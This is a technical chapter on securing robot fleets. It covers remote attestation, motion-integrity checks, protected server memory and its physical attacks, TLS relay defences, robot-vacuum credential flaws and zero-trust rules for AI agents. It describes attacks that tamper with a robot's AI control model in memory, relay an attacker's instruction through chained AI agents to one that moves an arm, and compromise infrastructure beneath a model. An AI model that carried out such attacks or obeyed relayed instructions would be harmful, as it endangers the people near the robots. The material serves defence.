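With an accurate SBOM, the owner knows what the maker shipped to robot 17. Finding out what the robot has loaded is harder, because an intruder with root access can make its software report anything. Remote attestation relies on a part of the robot that the intruder doesn't control, such as a TPM, to keep and sign a record of the loaded software.

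### The roles and one exchange

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document better known as RFC 9334, define the three main roles. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier judges the evidence and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to decide what the attester may do. In the warehouse, robot 17 is the attester, a server in the building is the verifier and the fleet controller is the relying party. One exchange goes like this:

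1. The verifier sends robot 17 a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The robot's TPM signs the nonce together with the contents of certain registers, which summarise the software loaded since the last restart. This signed statement is called a quote. The robot sends it with a log that lists each piece of software and its hash.
3. The verifier checks the signature with the attestation key it recorded at enrolment, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent.
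4. It recalculates the registers from the log, then compares the hashes in the log with its reference values.
5. It signs a result, for example that robot 17 is running firmware 12 and an approved model, valid for 15 minutes.
6. The fleet controller checks the verifier's signature and applies its own rules. It might let a robot with an outdated camera driver return to its charger but give it no new tasks.

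The nonce stops an intruder from reusing a good quote recorded earlier. One robot could still pass off another's fresh quote as its own, so the evidence also has to be tied to the robot's identity and connection.

In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the robot itself carries the verifier's signed result to the fleet controller. In their background-check model, the robot gives its evidence to the controller, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. A passport works for several relying parties and remains usable during a short verifier outage, so it suits a busy fleet better. The background check gives a more recent result, but every new session depends on the verifier.

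A TPM usually needs a fraction of a second to sign a quote, so a robot can't produce one for each command. If each robot in a fleet of 200 attests every 10 minutes, the verifier handles one exchange every 3 seconds on average. If results are valid for 15 minutes, every robot can keep working through a 5-minute verifier outage. However, an intruder who loads a malicious program just after a good quote can keep using the old result for up to 15 minutes, unless the verifier alerts the controller when the next quote fails.

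Nonces suit robots because they don't require the robot to have a trustworthy clock. Birkholz and colleagues also describe signed timestamps, which do require one, and identifiers that a server broadcasts at intervals. With a new identifier every minute, the verifier doesn't have to store 200 nonces, but it will accept evidence that is a minute old.

An attacker who controls the verifier can approve any robot. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party can first request evidence about the verifier's own software. Another machine has to check that evidence, so the owner still has to trust some machine without a further check, preferably a small one that only checks evidence.

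### How the registers record what a robot loads

A TPM typically has 24 of these registers. When the robot restarts, the ones for start-up code return to zero. Software cannot write a chosen value into them. It can only give the TPM the hash of a component, which the TPM combines with the register's current value:

new register = H(old register ‖ H(component))

In measured boot, each piece of start-up code hashes the next piece, extends the register in this way and only then runs that piece. Suppose the robot loads a bootloader A, a kernel B and a control program C. Starting from r₀ = 0:

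r₁ = H(r₀ ‖ H(A))

r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ H(B))

r₃ = H(r₂ ‖ H(C))

The final value therefore depends on all three components and on their order:

r₃ = H(H(H(0 ‖ H(A)) ‖ H(B)) ‖ H(C))

As a simplified example, suppose the three components have the hashes 12, 45 and 81. Instead of using the outer hash function, each step multiplies the old register value by 7, adds the new component's hash and keeps the last three digits.

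| What the robot loads | After one component | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 129 | 984 |
| A, C, B | 12 | 165 | 200 |
| A, an altered B with hash 46, C | 12 | 130 | 991 |

The second robot has loaded the same files as the first, but in a different order. The order can affect security, for example if a robot opens its network service before it loads the firewall. On the third robot, the bootloader recorded the altered kernel's hash before running the kernel, so the kernel can't remove that hash.

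With this simple arithmetic, an intruder could repair the register by choosing a third component with the hash 74, since 7 × 130 + 74 = 984. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256. Restarting the robot clears the register, but the bootloader then measures the altered kernel again.

The chain has to begin with code that nothing else has measured. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM depends on another component to supply measurements. An attacker who can change the first code that runs can make it send the TPM the hash of a clean bootloader and then start a different one. The first code should therefore be in read-only memory, and the verifier has to trust the maker's claim that it works correctly.

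Robot 17 also has twelve motor controllers, which the main computer's TPM doesn't measure. If each controller can sign its own evidence, the main computer should collect the signed evidence and forward it to the verifier unchanged. If it sends only its own summary of the controllers' state, an intruder on the main computer can falsely report that they are fine.

### Measuring the control model

Measured boot usually ends with the kernel. On Linux, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can continue by measuring files. The kernel hashes a file when a program runs or opens it, adds the hash to a log and extends a TPM register.

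Programs start in a slightly different order each time, so this register has a different final value after every restart, even on a robot that hasn't been tampered with. The verifier therefore has to check the log instead of comparing the register with a fixed value. It first confirms that the listed hashes, in the listed order, produce the value in the quote, then looks up each file separately.

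The builder has to make sure that IMA's rules cover the model. A widely used built-in rule set measures programs, libraries, kernel modules and any file that root reads. If the control model's process runs as its own user, as it should, these rules may not cover the weights, and a robot with altered weights would then pass every check. The builder should add a rule for the model's directory and confirm that the log has an entry for every file in the model's signed manifest, including the adapter and config.json.

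Hashing all the weights this way delays the model's start. The owner can avoid most of the delay by putting the model in a read-only partition with a hash tree, like the system partition's. The kernel then extends the register with only the top hash and checks each block as the robot reads it. Alternatively, the loading program can verify the model's signature and extend the register with the manifest's hash. The verifier then relies on the loading program to do this correctly, so it should check that program's hash in the log.

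### Who supplies the reference values

A verifier needs to know what the hashes should be. The robot's maker can supply them for the firmware, and the chip makers can supply them for their own start-up code. The owner has to supply them for anything added later, such as the parcel-scanning program or a model fine-tuned in-house. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* includes a proposed standard format, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, that would let a verifier import values from different suppliers. The format was still a draft in early 2026.

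If the verifier compares only the final value of a register, it needs a separate reference value for every combination of components. Three firmware versions, four models and two adapters give 24 combinations. With the log, the verifier needs only one set of hashes for each of the nine items. It should still have a rule about which components can be used together, because an old adapter may not suit new weights. Details that differ between robots, such as camera calibration, should go in a separate register or stay out of the measurements. Otherwise, each robot will need its own reference values.

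Suppose the maker releases firmware 13 on Monday evening and sends its reference values on Tuesday. Any robot that updates overnight reports hashes that the verifier has never seen, and the verifier cannot tell an honest robot on new firmware from one running malware. If all 200 robots update, all 200 lose their approval. Someone will probably restore service by switching off the check, and the staff will take the next alarm less seriously. The order of an update therefore matters:

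1. The maker calculates the reference values from the finished image, signs them and publishes them with it.
2. The owner's verifier imports them and confirms that it has a complete set. Only then does the update server offer the image to any robot.
3. Two robots install the update. If their quotes fail, the owner stops and fixes the reference values while the other 198 carry on working.
4. During the rest of the rollout, the verifier accepts both firmware 12 and firmware 13.
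5. On a set date, the owner removes the values for firmware 12. A robot that an attacker has moved back to the old version then fails.

Robots coming out of storage will fail attestation too. The fleet controller needs a rule that lets them reach only the update server until they have a current version.

The owner should also keep the evidence and reference values confidential. Birkholz and colleagues note that an attacker who learns which robots run a weak firmware version knows which ones to attack.

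### Changes after loading

All these measurements describe files at the moment the robot loaded them. Suppose an intruder uses the flaw in libframe to take over the camera driver on robot 17, then gains root access and alters the control model in memory. No file has changed, so the kernel has nothing new to measure. The next quote contains a fresh nonce, a valid signature and the same good hashes as before.

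The nonce proves only that the TPM signed the quote recently. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in it may be much older than the signature. If robot 17 last restarted 30 days ago, its quote describes the start-up code it loaded then.

Regular restarts shorten this period and clear malware that exists only in memory. Birkholz and colleagues mention a timer in protected hardware that forces a restart if it stops receiving good, recent attestation results. This also defeats malware that blocks restarts to avoid an update. A robot should restart this way only when it is parked, because a sudden restart could make it drop a load.

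A program can also check the weights while the robot works. Divide the 14 GB into 3.5 million blocks of 4 kB and suppose an intruder changes a fraction q of them. A check of m random blocks misses the change with a probability of about

(1 − q)^m

Merging a malicious adapter into two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers changes about 15% of the weights. Checking 100 blocks then misses the change less than once in ten million attempts. But if the intruder has changed only one block, the same check finds it 0.003% of the time. The check also works only if the intruder can't interfere with the checking program or show it a clean copy of the weights.

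### Checking how an arm moves

Some researchers check the robot's movements instead of its memory. Their methods can catch an attack that leaves every file intact, as long as the attack changes how the robot moves.

*TAT* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) defines trajectory integrity as the property that a robot arm follows its intended path. Earlier attestation methods check which instructions a program executes or how data flows through it, but a program can execute the right instructions with a wrong position or speed. TAT represents the movements a task should produce as a Timed Motion Event Graph, then combines records of motion events with joint measurements to check whether the actual movement matches the graph.

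The researchers built a prototype on an open-source robotic arm and ran it with real task programs. It added at most 0.14% to running time and 2.30% to memory use. They also altered various motion settings and report that TAT was effective against these changes. A buyer would want to know the smallest deviation it detects, because an error that wouldn't matter when stacking boxes can ruin a part during welding.

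In *Janus*, Longari, Jannone and colleagues put the check inside the robot's own controller. They use TrustZone, a feature of many Arm processors that separates a "secure world" from the "normal world", where ordinary software runs, including the robot's control code. A timer in the secure world regularly interrupts the control code to run the check. Ordinary software can't delay the timer or read the most important sensors before the check does.

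The check compares the arm's momentum, calculated from the sensors, with the momentum that the motors' torques should have produced. The difference gives a signal r, which follows

dr/dt = K(τ − r)

where τ is the unexplained torque and K is a setting that the builder chooses. If an attack suddenly adds a constant torque, r rises towards it as

r(t) = τ(1 − e^(−Kt))

A larger K makes r rise faster. When r exceeds a threshold, the secure world stops the motors, and the controller needs a restart. Stopping the motors suits an arm bolted to the floor, but a legged robot would fall over.

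Longari and colleagues tried 14 attacks on a simulated arm with two joints. They tested each attack on four paths with three versions of the alarm signal, for a total of 168 results.

| Attack | Alarms | Largest deviation from the path |
|---|---|---|
| Noise or a fixed error in the position reading | 48 of 48 | 2.26 mm |
| Noise in the output to the motors | 24 of 24 | 4.78 mm |
| Motors held at a constant torque | 24 of 24 | 51.99 mm |
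| Altered control settings | 37 of 48 | 88.47 mm |
| Position reading that drifts slowly | 10 of 24 | 280.80 mm |

Overall, 143 of the 168 results (85%) were alarms. The best version of the signal, which adds up the difference over the whole movement, caught 50 of 56 attacks (89%). These rates depend heavily on the choice of attacks, and a patient attacker would choose a slow drift. The researchers think slow drifts pose a limited threat of physical damage but accept that they could spoil products. A 28-centimetre error could still move an arm into a space where a person is standing.

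The runs without an attack triggered no alarms, but the researchers had set the thresholds to avoid alarms in those runs. More encouragingly, when they compared a real robot's six motors with a simulation, the resulting signal was about a thousand times smaller than the thresholds.

The check took 1.408 milliseconds on a small development board, of which switching between the two worlds took only 0.012 milliseconds. The whole check would take up 14% of a 10-millisecond control cycle. A controller on the same board with a 1-millisecond cycle would have to spread the check over more than one cycle.

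Janus treats the commanded movement as correct and checks only whether the arm carries it out. If someone alters the control model so that it commands a smooth movement into a person, the arm will perform it exactly and Janus will raise no alarm. TAT probably has a related problem with AI models, because it needs an intended path for comparison, and a model that plans from camera images may produce a new path every time. Both methods therefore suit programmed industrial arms better than the warehouse's robots. For the warehouse's robots, simple speed and force limits in the motor controllers cover some of the same risk.

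### When the model runs in a data centre

Some control models are too large for a robot's computer, so the robot sends camera images to a data centre, where a server runs the model and returns the actions. The server is then the attester, and the robots rely on the attestation result. The owner may have no access to the building and may not want the cloud company's staff to read or change the model.

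Recent server processors from Intel and AMD can run a virtual machine in memory that the processor encrypts, so that other software on the same server, including the cloud company's own, can't read it. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have a similar protected mode. A model's owner can use them like this:

1. The processor starts the virtual machine and hashes its initial contents.
2. The verifier sends a nonce. The processor and the GPU each return a signed report that contains it, one about the virtual machine and one about the GPU's firmware and settings.
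3. The verifier traces the signatures to the chips' makers and compares the reports with its reference values.
4. If both pass, a key server releases the key that decrypts the model's weights.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, checks them against their signed manifest and begins to serve the robots.

According to Birkholz and colleagues, one of the main uses of attestation is to release a model only to hardware that passes it. This protects the developer's trade secrets as well as the robots.

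The processor's first report covers only what was in the virtual machine when it started. If the weights arrive later, the owner has to extend the measurements to include them, as on a robot. The verifier also has to confirm that the processor and the GPU are in the same server. Otherwise an attacker could run the model on a server that doesn't protect it and present a genuine report from a GPU elsewhere.

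### Physical attacks on protected memory

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 defeated the protection on server processors. In each, researchers placed a small circuit between the processor and its memory. The circuit for Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and two British universities, cost about $50 and redirected memory accesses. WireTap and TEE.fail, both by groups led from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe the encrypted data. The researchers recovered secret keys by looking for repeated results, because the encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same result.

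A newer attack targets a much smaller chip, Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller, which a builder might use in a robot's components. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes using a laser to restore a debugging function that the chip's settings were meant to disable permanently, and then reading a stored secret.

| Attack | Hardware affected | Access the attacker needs | Equipment cost | Maker's position |
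|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Brief access to the memory slots | About $50 | Intel and AMD: physical attacks are outside what the protection covers |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Access to the memory slots and control of the server's software | Under $1,000 | Intel: the same |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with newer DDR5 memory, and NVIDIA GPUs that rely on them | Access to the memory slots and control of the server's software | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD: the same |
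| Ledger Donjon's laser attack (2026) | RP2350 microcontroller, revision A4 | Possession of the chip and destructive preparation | About $250,000 | Raspberry Pi invites such research and had issued A4 after earlier findings |

The makers' position reasonably describes their products, but cloud customers often buy this protection because they don't want to trust the people who run the data centre, who can reach the memory slots. An owner who trusts the data centre's guards and staff faces little risk from these attacks.

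A stolen attestation key does more damage than a stolen model, because an attacker can use it to sign false reports on an ordinary, unprotected computer. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered such keys. A verifier that accepts any genuine Intel or AMD chip will accept the false reports, even if the key came from a chip the attacker bought second-hand and took apart at home. Birkholz and colleagues recommend narrowing trust to specific devices for reasons like this. The model's owner can ask the cloud company for a list of the chips in its building and reject all others, just as the warehouse's enrolment server rejects TPMs that aren't on its list, but this doesn't protect against someone inside the building.

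Intel's processors commonly sign their reports with P-256, one of the curves in doubt since December 2026, while AMD's use P-384. The owner should ask both companies when they will offer post-quantum signatures.

### Flaws beneath the measurements

An attacker doesn't need to touch the hardware if the measuring code has a flaw. Anthropic's Claude models found such a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source design. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification defines the functions of a root of trust, including starting the measurement chain, for the main chips in every device on a cloud platform.

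Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs break a program's unwritten rules and rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that telling the AI model which rule the code had to obey raised the best result on 21 known bugs from 11 to 21. Designers of a root of trust could therefore write rules for such tests, starting with the requirement that the chip run exactly the code it measured.

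A Caliptra flaw made public in August 2026 broke that rule. OSV's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026), an entry in an open database of software flaws, describes how an attacker could change firmware after Caliptra verified it but before Caliptra loaded it. Attestation would still report the original firmware's hash. The attacker would first need control of the firmware on another part of the chip. The entry doesn't name the finder, so this may or may not be the bug from Anthropic's tests. NIST (2026) lists the Caliptra project as the source of the report.

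This flaw is in Caliptra's ROM, which a maker can't rewrite in finished chips. A separate flaw, in the firmware that Caliptra runs after starting, is easier to repair. According to OSV's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026), the firmware didn't correctly check the result of one of its own functions, so an attacker could bypass verification during an update. Buyers of servers with Caliptra should ask for both the ROM and firmware versions, since an update changes only the firmware.

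Verifiers can also accept vulnerable firmware because its hash is correct. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (November 2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. Anthropic helped patch the flaw but expected the fix could take months to reach machines in use. Until then, a server with the old firmware produces accurate measurements that match its maker's reference values. The verifier's owner has to decide when to stop accepting those values, and doing so too early would shut down every server that has not received the fix.

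*Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes an October demonstration by NVIDIA and the security company Eclypsium. It showed how someone who compromises the infrastructure beneath an AI model could affect the model and its reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it. Eclypsium sells protection for firmware and AI infrastructure, so it gains when customers worry about such attacks. The demonstration is evidence that the attack is possible, but it doesn't measure how often anyone attempts it. A model's owner can still use it as a reason to ask a cloud company which parts of the server its attestation evidence covers. A report that covers the virtual machine and the GPU may leave out the network card and the small computer that administrators use to manage the server remotely.

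### Changing one measured file

The tester needs a spare robot with its motors disabled and a file that the robot measures but doesn't block. If secure boot or a signature check rejects the altered file, the robot never loads it and the tester learns little about attestation. The navigation program's settings file may be suitable. To use config.json, the tester can switch the model's signature check to warning mode on this robot only.

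1. Restart the robot with the original file and confirm that the verifier approves it. Keep a copy of this quote.
2. Change one digit in the file and restart the program that reads it. The program should start normally. At the next exchange, the verifier should raise an alarm that names the file, and the fleet controller should stop giving the robot tasks.
3. Restore the original file without restarting the robot. The verifier should still refuse it, because the altered file's hash is part of the register until the next restart.
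4. Have the robot send a log in which the altered file has its old hash. The verifier should refuse this too, because the log no longer produces the register's value.
5. Answer a new request with the quote from step 1. The verifier should notice the old nonce.
6. Restart the robot with the original file. The verifier should approve it again.

If step 2 produces no alarm, the measurement rules probably don't cover the file. If the alarm comes only from the robot, the comparison is running in the robot's own software, where an intruder with root access can switch it off. A verifier that passes step 2 but fails step 4 is reading the log without checking it against the signed register.

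Finally, the tester stops the attestation program on the robot and waits. The fleet controller should withdraw the robot's access when the robot's last attestation result expires, after 15 minutes at most. If the controller keeps sending commands after that, an intruder can avoid attestation by stopping the program.

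## Checking both sides before a command is carried out

Robot 17 now has a certificate, signed software and a recent attestation result. The fleet controller needs all three as well, because a controller that an intruder has taken over still has a valid certificate. Each side must therefore check the other before the robot moves. Even a controller that passes these checks should be able to send robot 17 only the commands that the current task requires.

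### From a new connection to the first movement

A session between the two goes like this:

1. Robot 17 opens a mutual TLS connection to the fleet controller. Each end sends a fresh public value, called a key share, and proves its identity with its certificate.
2. Each end's security hardware signs evidence about its software. The evidence also covers the verifier's random number and a hash of the key share that this end is using.
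3. The verifier checks both sets of evidence and signs a result for each. The robot checks the controller's result, and the controller checks the robot's.
4. The enforcement point on the robot asks the decision point what this controller may ask of robot 17. The answer might be to drive in aisles 1 to 12 at up to 2 metres a second for one hour, with no changes to software or maps.
5. Both ends derive a secret key for commands from the TLS connection. They discard it when the session ends.
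6. The controller adds a counter and an authentication code to each command. The robot checks both, checks the command against the limits from step 4, and only then moves.

An authentication code is a short value that the sender computes from a message and a key that both ends share. For command number i, with content cᵢ and session key k, it is

tagᵢ = MAC(k, i ‖ cᵢ)

where MAC is a standard function such as HMAC-SHA-256. An attacker on the Wi-Fi who changes the speed in a command can't compute the new tag without k. The counter prevents the attacker from recording a valid command and sending it again, because the robot accepts only numbers higher than the last one. It should tolerate gaps, since radio links lose packets. At 50 commands a second, a 32-bit counter lasts 2.7 years.

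The counter doesn't detect delays. If an attacker delays every command by two seconds without changing their order, the numbers still rise, but a robot driving at 2 metres a second is following instructions meant for a point 4 metres behind it. To catch this, the robot can number its own status messages and have the controller copy the latest number into each command. The robot then rejects any command whose number belongs to a status message it sent more than, say, 100 milliseconds ago. It times this on its own clock, so the two clocks don't have to agree.

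TLS already protects every message with an equivalent code and counter. If the TLS connection ends in the program that drives the wheels, the builder only needs to add the delay check. If the connection ends earlier, for example at a gateway that forwards the commands, the commands need their own codes.

Because both ends know the key k, the codes can't prove to an accident investigator which end wrote a command. An owner who needs such proof can have the controller sign a hash of its command log once a minute.

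### How a bad machine borrows a good machine's evidence

In one relay attack, malware on robot 17 forwards the verifier's nonce (a random number) to robot 18, which is healthy. Robot 18's TPM signs the nonce along with hashes of its own software, and robot 17 returns this signed quote as its own. The nonce is fresh, the signature is genuine and the hashes are good, but the verifier can catch this version of the attack by checking that the attestation key is the one it recorded for robot 17.

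That check doesn't stop a thief who has copied the fleet controller's TLS key. The thief sets up another computer at the controller's address, and robot 17 connects to it. When the robot requests evidence, the thief forwards the request to the real controller, which returns genuine evidence. The certificate and the evidence both identify the real controller, but the robot's connection ends at the thief's computer.

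Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, present a defence called TLSLatch. It relies on the key shares in TLS 1.3. The robot picks a secret x and sends X = gˣ, while the controller picks a secret y and sends Y = gʸ. Both can compute gˣʸ, from which they derive the connection's keys. Under TLSLatch, the controller's evidence includes

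b = H(role, group, Y)

where "role" marks the share as the server's and "group" names the mathematical setting. The robot computes the same hash from the Y it received, which leaves the thief two options:

- The thief sends a different share, Y′. The real controller's evidence covers Y, so the hashes don't match and the robot refuses.
- The thief passes on the real Y. The hashes match, but the thief doesn't know y and can't derive the keys. The thief's computer can then only carry encrypted messages that it cannot read or change.

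The defence fails if the software that requests the evidence accepts any share it receives, because the thief could then submit Y′. TLSLatch's program watches the traffic leaving its own machine and attests only shares that it sees there and can link to an open local connection. At the other end, a gate holds back outgoing data until the evidence passes verification. The application, its TLS library and its certificates do not change.

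Gu and colleagues tested TLSLatch between protected virtual machines on servers with Hygon processors. A new connection with a 1 kB request and reply took 2.19 milliseconds over plain TLS, 6.10 when only the server attested and 8.88 when both ends did. A robot would take much longer because its TPM signs quotes slowly.

TLSLatch covers only full handshakes, so the builder has to turn off the TLS shortcuts for resuming earlier connections. It doesn't renew the evidence while a connection is open, so the controller and robot must attest again or reconnect during an hour-long session. Its batch mode lets data through and confirms the evidence about 4.5 seconds later on average. A robot at full speed travels 9 metres in that time, so batch mode is unsuitable for movement commands.

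The binding also holds only if nobody can calculate y from Y. Common key shares use the 256-bit curves that have been in doubt since December 2026. New fleets should use a combined key share that adds ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum method for agreeing on keys.

*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) addresses a relay between parts of a single machine. Intel's SGX processors can run part of a program in an enclave, memory that other software can't read. Attestation covers the enclave but usually not the program that calls it, so malware could call a genuine enclave. PRA-TLS adds a trusted background program that measures the calling program and passes the evidence to the enclave. The evidence travels through the calling program, which could have obtained it from another, healthy machine.

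PRA-TLS prevents this with a secret key instead of the key share. The background program has its own enclave, and two enclaves from the same signer can derive the same secret key only if they run on the same processor. The background program's enclave encrypts the verifier's nonce with its key. The other enclave does the same and compares the results, which differ if the evidence came from another machine.

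Sasaki and colleagues used Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on a protocol's logic, to prove that their model resists replay, forgery and relay. The model assumes that TLS is a secure channel and that the kernel and the background program are sound. The proof therefore doesn't cover theft of a TLS key, and a builder who faces both attacks needs both bindings.

### Fitting the checks into 20 milliseconds

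In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets*, Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026) ran a TPM check on a small robot that receives 50 commands a second, the same rate as the warehouse's robots. The check took 314 milliseconds. If the robot repeated it for every command, it could accept only about three commands a second. If the robot ran it once per hour-long session, the check would add an average of less than 2 microseconds to each of the session's 180,000 commands.

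| Check | Time | Commands due in that time | When to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication code and counter | A few microseconds | None | Every command |
| New connection with TLSLatch at both ends | 8.88 ms | Less than 1 | Every session |
| TPM check on the small robot | 314 ms | 16 | Every session |
| New connection with PRA-TLS | 1,301 ms | 65 | Every session |

The times come from different hardware and cover different work, so they don't show which method is faster. PRA-TLS took 171 milliseconds to create an RSA key, and a faster type of key would avoid most of that time. A robot should open its next session while the current one is still running. Otherwise it will miss dozens of commands every hour and may brake each time.

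### Valid credentials with too much permission

In three recent cases, attackers could control robots because the system never asked what the sender was allowed to do.

A researcher known as tokay0 extracted the certificate from a Shark robot vacuum. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) reports that this took physical access and a debugging connection, but that everything afterwards worked through the cloud. Each vacuum receives instructions through its own record on Amazon's cloud service. The certificate should have given access only to the record of the vacuum it came from, but the maker's access policy let its holder write to the records of other Shark devices in the same cloud region.

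According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, the record had a field named Exec_Command, and the vacuum ran any short text placed there with full control of its system. In 24 hours, tokay0 counted 1,517,605 serial numbers in one region, and responses from 673,816 of those devices (44%) suggested that they supported the command. He took control only of vacuums he had bought, so he did not confirm how many of the others were vulnerable. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone had attacked customers.

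The maker, SharkNinja, received the report on 1 March 2026. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, dates the fix to 20 July, a week after tokay0 published. The company could fix the flaw entirely in its cloud by limiting each certificate to its own device's record.

The DJI Romo, another robot vacuum, had a similar fault. Sammy Azdoufal, who owned one, wanted to steer it with a game controller, so he extracted the token that proved it was his. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that the same token gave access to the cameras, microphones and maps of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers.

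DJI says it found the fault itself in late January, and it installed fixes on 8 and 10 February. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of misuse and promised Azdoufal $30,000. The Romo line already had three security certifications, so certification doesn't guarantee that someone has tried one customer's credentials on another customer's robot.

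Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, whose administration page was open to anyone on its Wi-Fi, also lacked the earlier checks. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) describes a command link with no authentication or encryption. An attacker could record the operator's traffic, imitate the control tablet and take over the robot. A later advisory, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), adds that an attacker with a modified app could join a session without the operator noticing. An attacker on the same network could also disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. Neither advisory listed a fix when it appeared.

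| Robot | What the attacker needed | What the system failed to check |
|---|---|---|
| Shark vacuums | The certificate from one vacuum | Whether the certificate belonged to the vacuum receiving the command |
| DJI Romo | The token for one vacuum | Whether the token's owner owned the other vacuums |
| Vision 60 | Access to its network | Who sent the command |

Authentication codes and counters would have stopped the recorded commands on the Vision 60, but not the attacks on the Shark or the Romo, whose clouds would have approved the attacker's session. A fleet owner can avoid this fault by writing the robot's name into the access rule, so that a certificate for robot N can reach only robot N's topics and records. The fleet controller needs wider access, which is a reason to give it a separate rule instead of loosening the robots' rule.

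### When an AI agent chooses the command

A fixed list of permitted commands is harder to write when an AI model chooses the movements, because the same arm movement may be harmless in an empty room and dangerous beside a person. *When Agents Control Robots* (Ranathunga, Fernando and Rea, 2026) proposes a set of rules for this, the Zero Trust Policy Model (ZTPM). Its 25 types of rule cover who is acting, what information enters the model's reasoning, which tools it may use, how its behaviour changes over time, and how one AI agent passes authority to another.

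Before each action, ZTPM assigns a physical impact tier:

tier = max(tool, settings, surroundings)

A gripper might have a base tier of 1. A high force setting could raise it to 2, and a person standing nearby could raise it to 3.

| Tier | Possible harm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No physical effect | Allow and record |
| 1 | Fully reversible | Allow and record |
| 2 | Reversible with effort | Allow if the agent's trust score is high enough, otherwise ask a person |
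| 3 | Damaged equipment or minor injury | Ask a person, and refuse if nobody answers in time |
| 4 | Serious injury or major damage | Refuse, unless the action has prior dual authorisation |

The rules also cover sequences of movements, because movements that are each permitted can together cause a collision. When agents delegate to each other, an agent that only plans may pass an attacker's instruction to one that can move the arm. The possible harm then depends on the most powerful agent in the chain, so each agent should be able to pass on only part of its own authority.

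Ranathunga and colleagues tested whether, without such rules, AI models slow a robot down near people. They used a UR3e, a small industrial arm that four AI agents control from written instructions. Every run used the same sweeping movement, and the instructions didn't mention speed. They ran each of two models ten times in each of three situations, for a total of 60 runs.

| Situation | Gemma 4, mean speed | Claude Sonnet 4.6, mean speed |
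|---|---|---|
| No mention of surroundings | 0.50 radians/s | 0.42 radians/s |
| Fragile glass below the arm's path | 0.50 radians/s | 0.17 radians/s |
| Person half a metre from the base | 0.50 radians/s | 0.21 radians/s |

Gemma didn't adjust its speed to the surroundings. Claude slowed down more for the glass than for the person, and its speeds near the person ranged from 0.15 to 0.30. With the arm stretched out half a metre, 0.5 radians a second moves the tip at 25 centimetres a second, so none of these speeds was extreme. The experiment is small, newer models may behave differently, and the prompt described the glass and the person in a sentence, so the models didn't have to detect them from camera images. The experiment still supports the main argument, because an owner can't rely on a speed limit that varies between models and between runs.

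The researchers haven't yet built the software to enforce their rules. On paper, they compared the rules with five types of attack and found at least one rule that applied to each. Asking a person takes far longer than 20 milliseconds, so in the warehouse the tiers would suit whole tasks, while motor controllers should enforce each tier's speed limit on every command. The tiers depend on correct sensor data about the person, so false data can defeat them.

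### Limiting what each ROS 2 program may send

DDS Security, the extension that ROS 2 leaves off by default, authenticates the programs that exchange messages and limits the topics each may use. Every protected program has a folder that contains its private key and certificate, the certificates of the authorities it trusts, and two signed files. The governance file sets rules for the whole network, such as whether programs without certificates may join and which traffic to encrypt. The permissions file lists the topics that this program may publish or read. In simplified form, the permissions for two programs on robot 17 might be:

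```
navigation   publish   /robot17/cmd_vel
navigation   read      /robot17/map
model        publish   /robot17/proposed_path
model        read      /robot17/camera
```

When two programs discover each other, they exchange certificates and permissions files, prove that they hold their private keys, and agree on a shared secret. Each then gives the other the keys for the topics they may both use. If the control model tries to send speeds to /robot17/cmd_vel, the program that drives the wheels rejects them.

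ROS 2 includes command-line tools, called SROS2, that create the keys and files. One of them can write a first draft of the permissions by watching a running system. The draft lists only what is communicating at that moment, so it may leave out rare functions such as docking and include a test program that somebody forgot to stop. The builder should run every function first and then read the draft line by line. The enforcement setting also matters because a program without keys still starts, unprotected, in "Permissive" mode. "Enforce" mode prevents it from starting.

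Builders often leave DDS Security off because they expect it to be slow. In *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) measured the average delay of a million ROS 2 messages on a local network under different protections. A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts all traffic between two machines.

| Protection | Average delay compared with none |
|---|---|
| DDS Security | 1.55 times |
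| VPN | 3.06 times |
| Both | 4.19 times |

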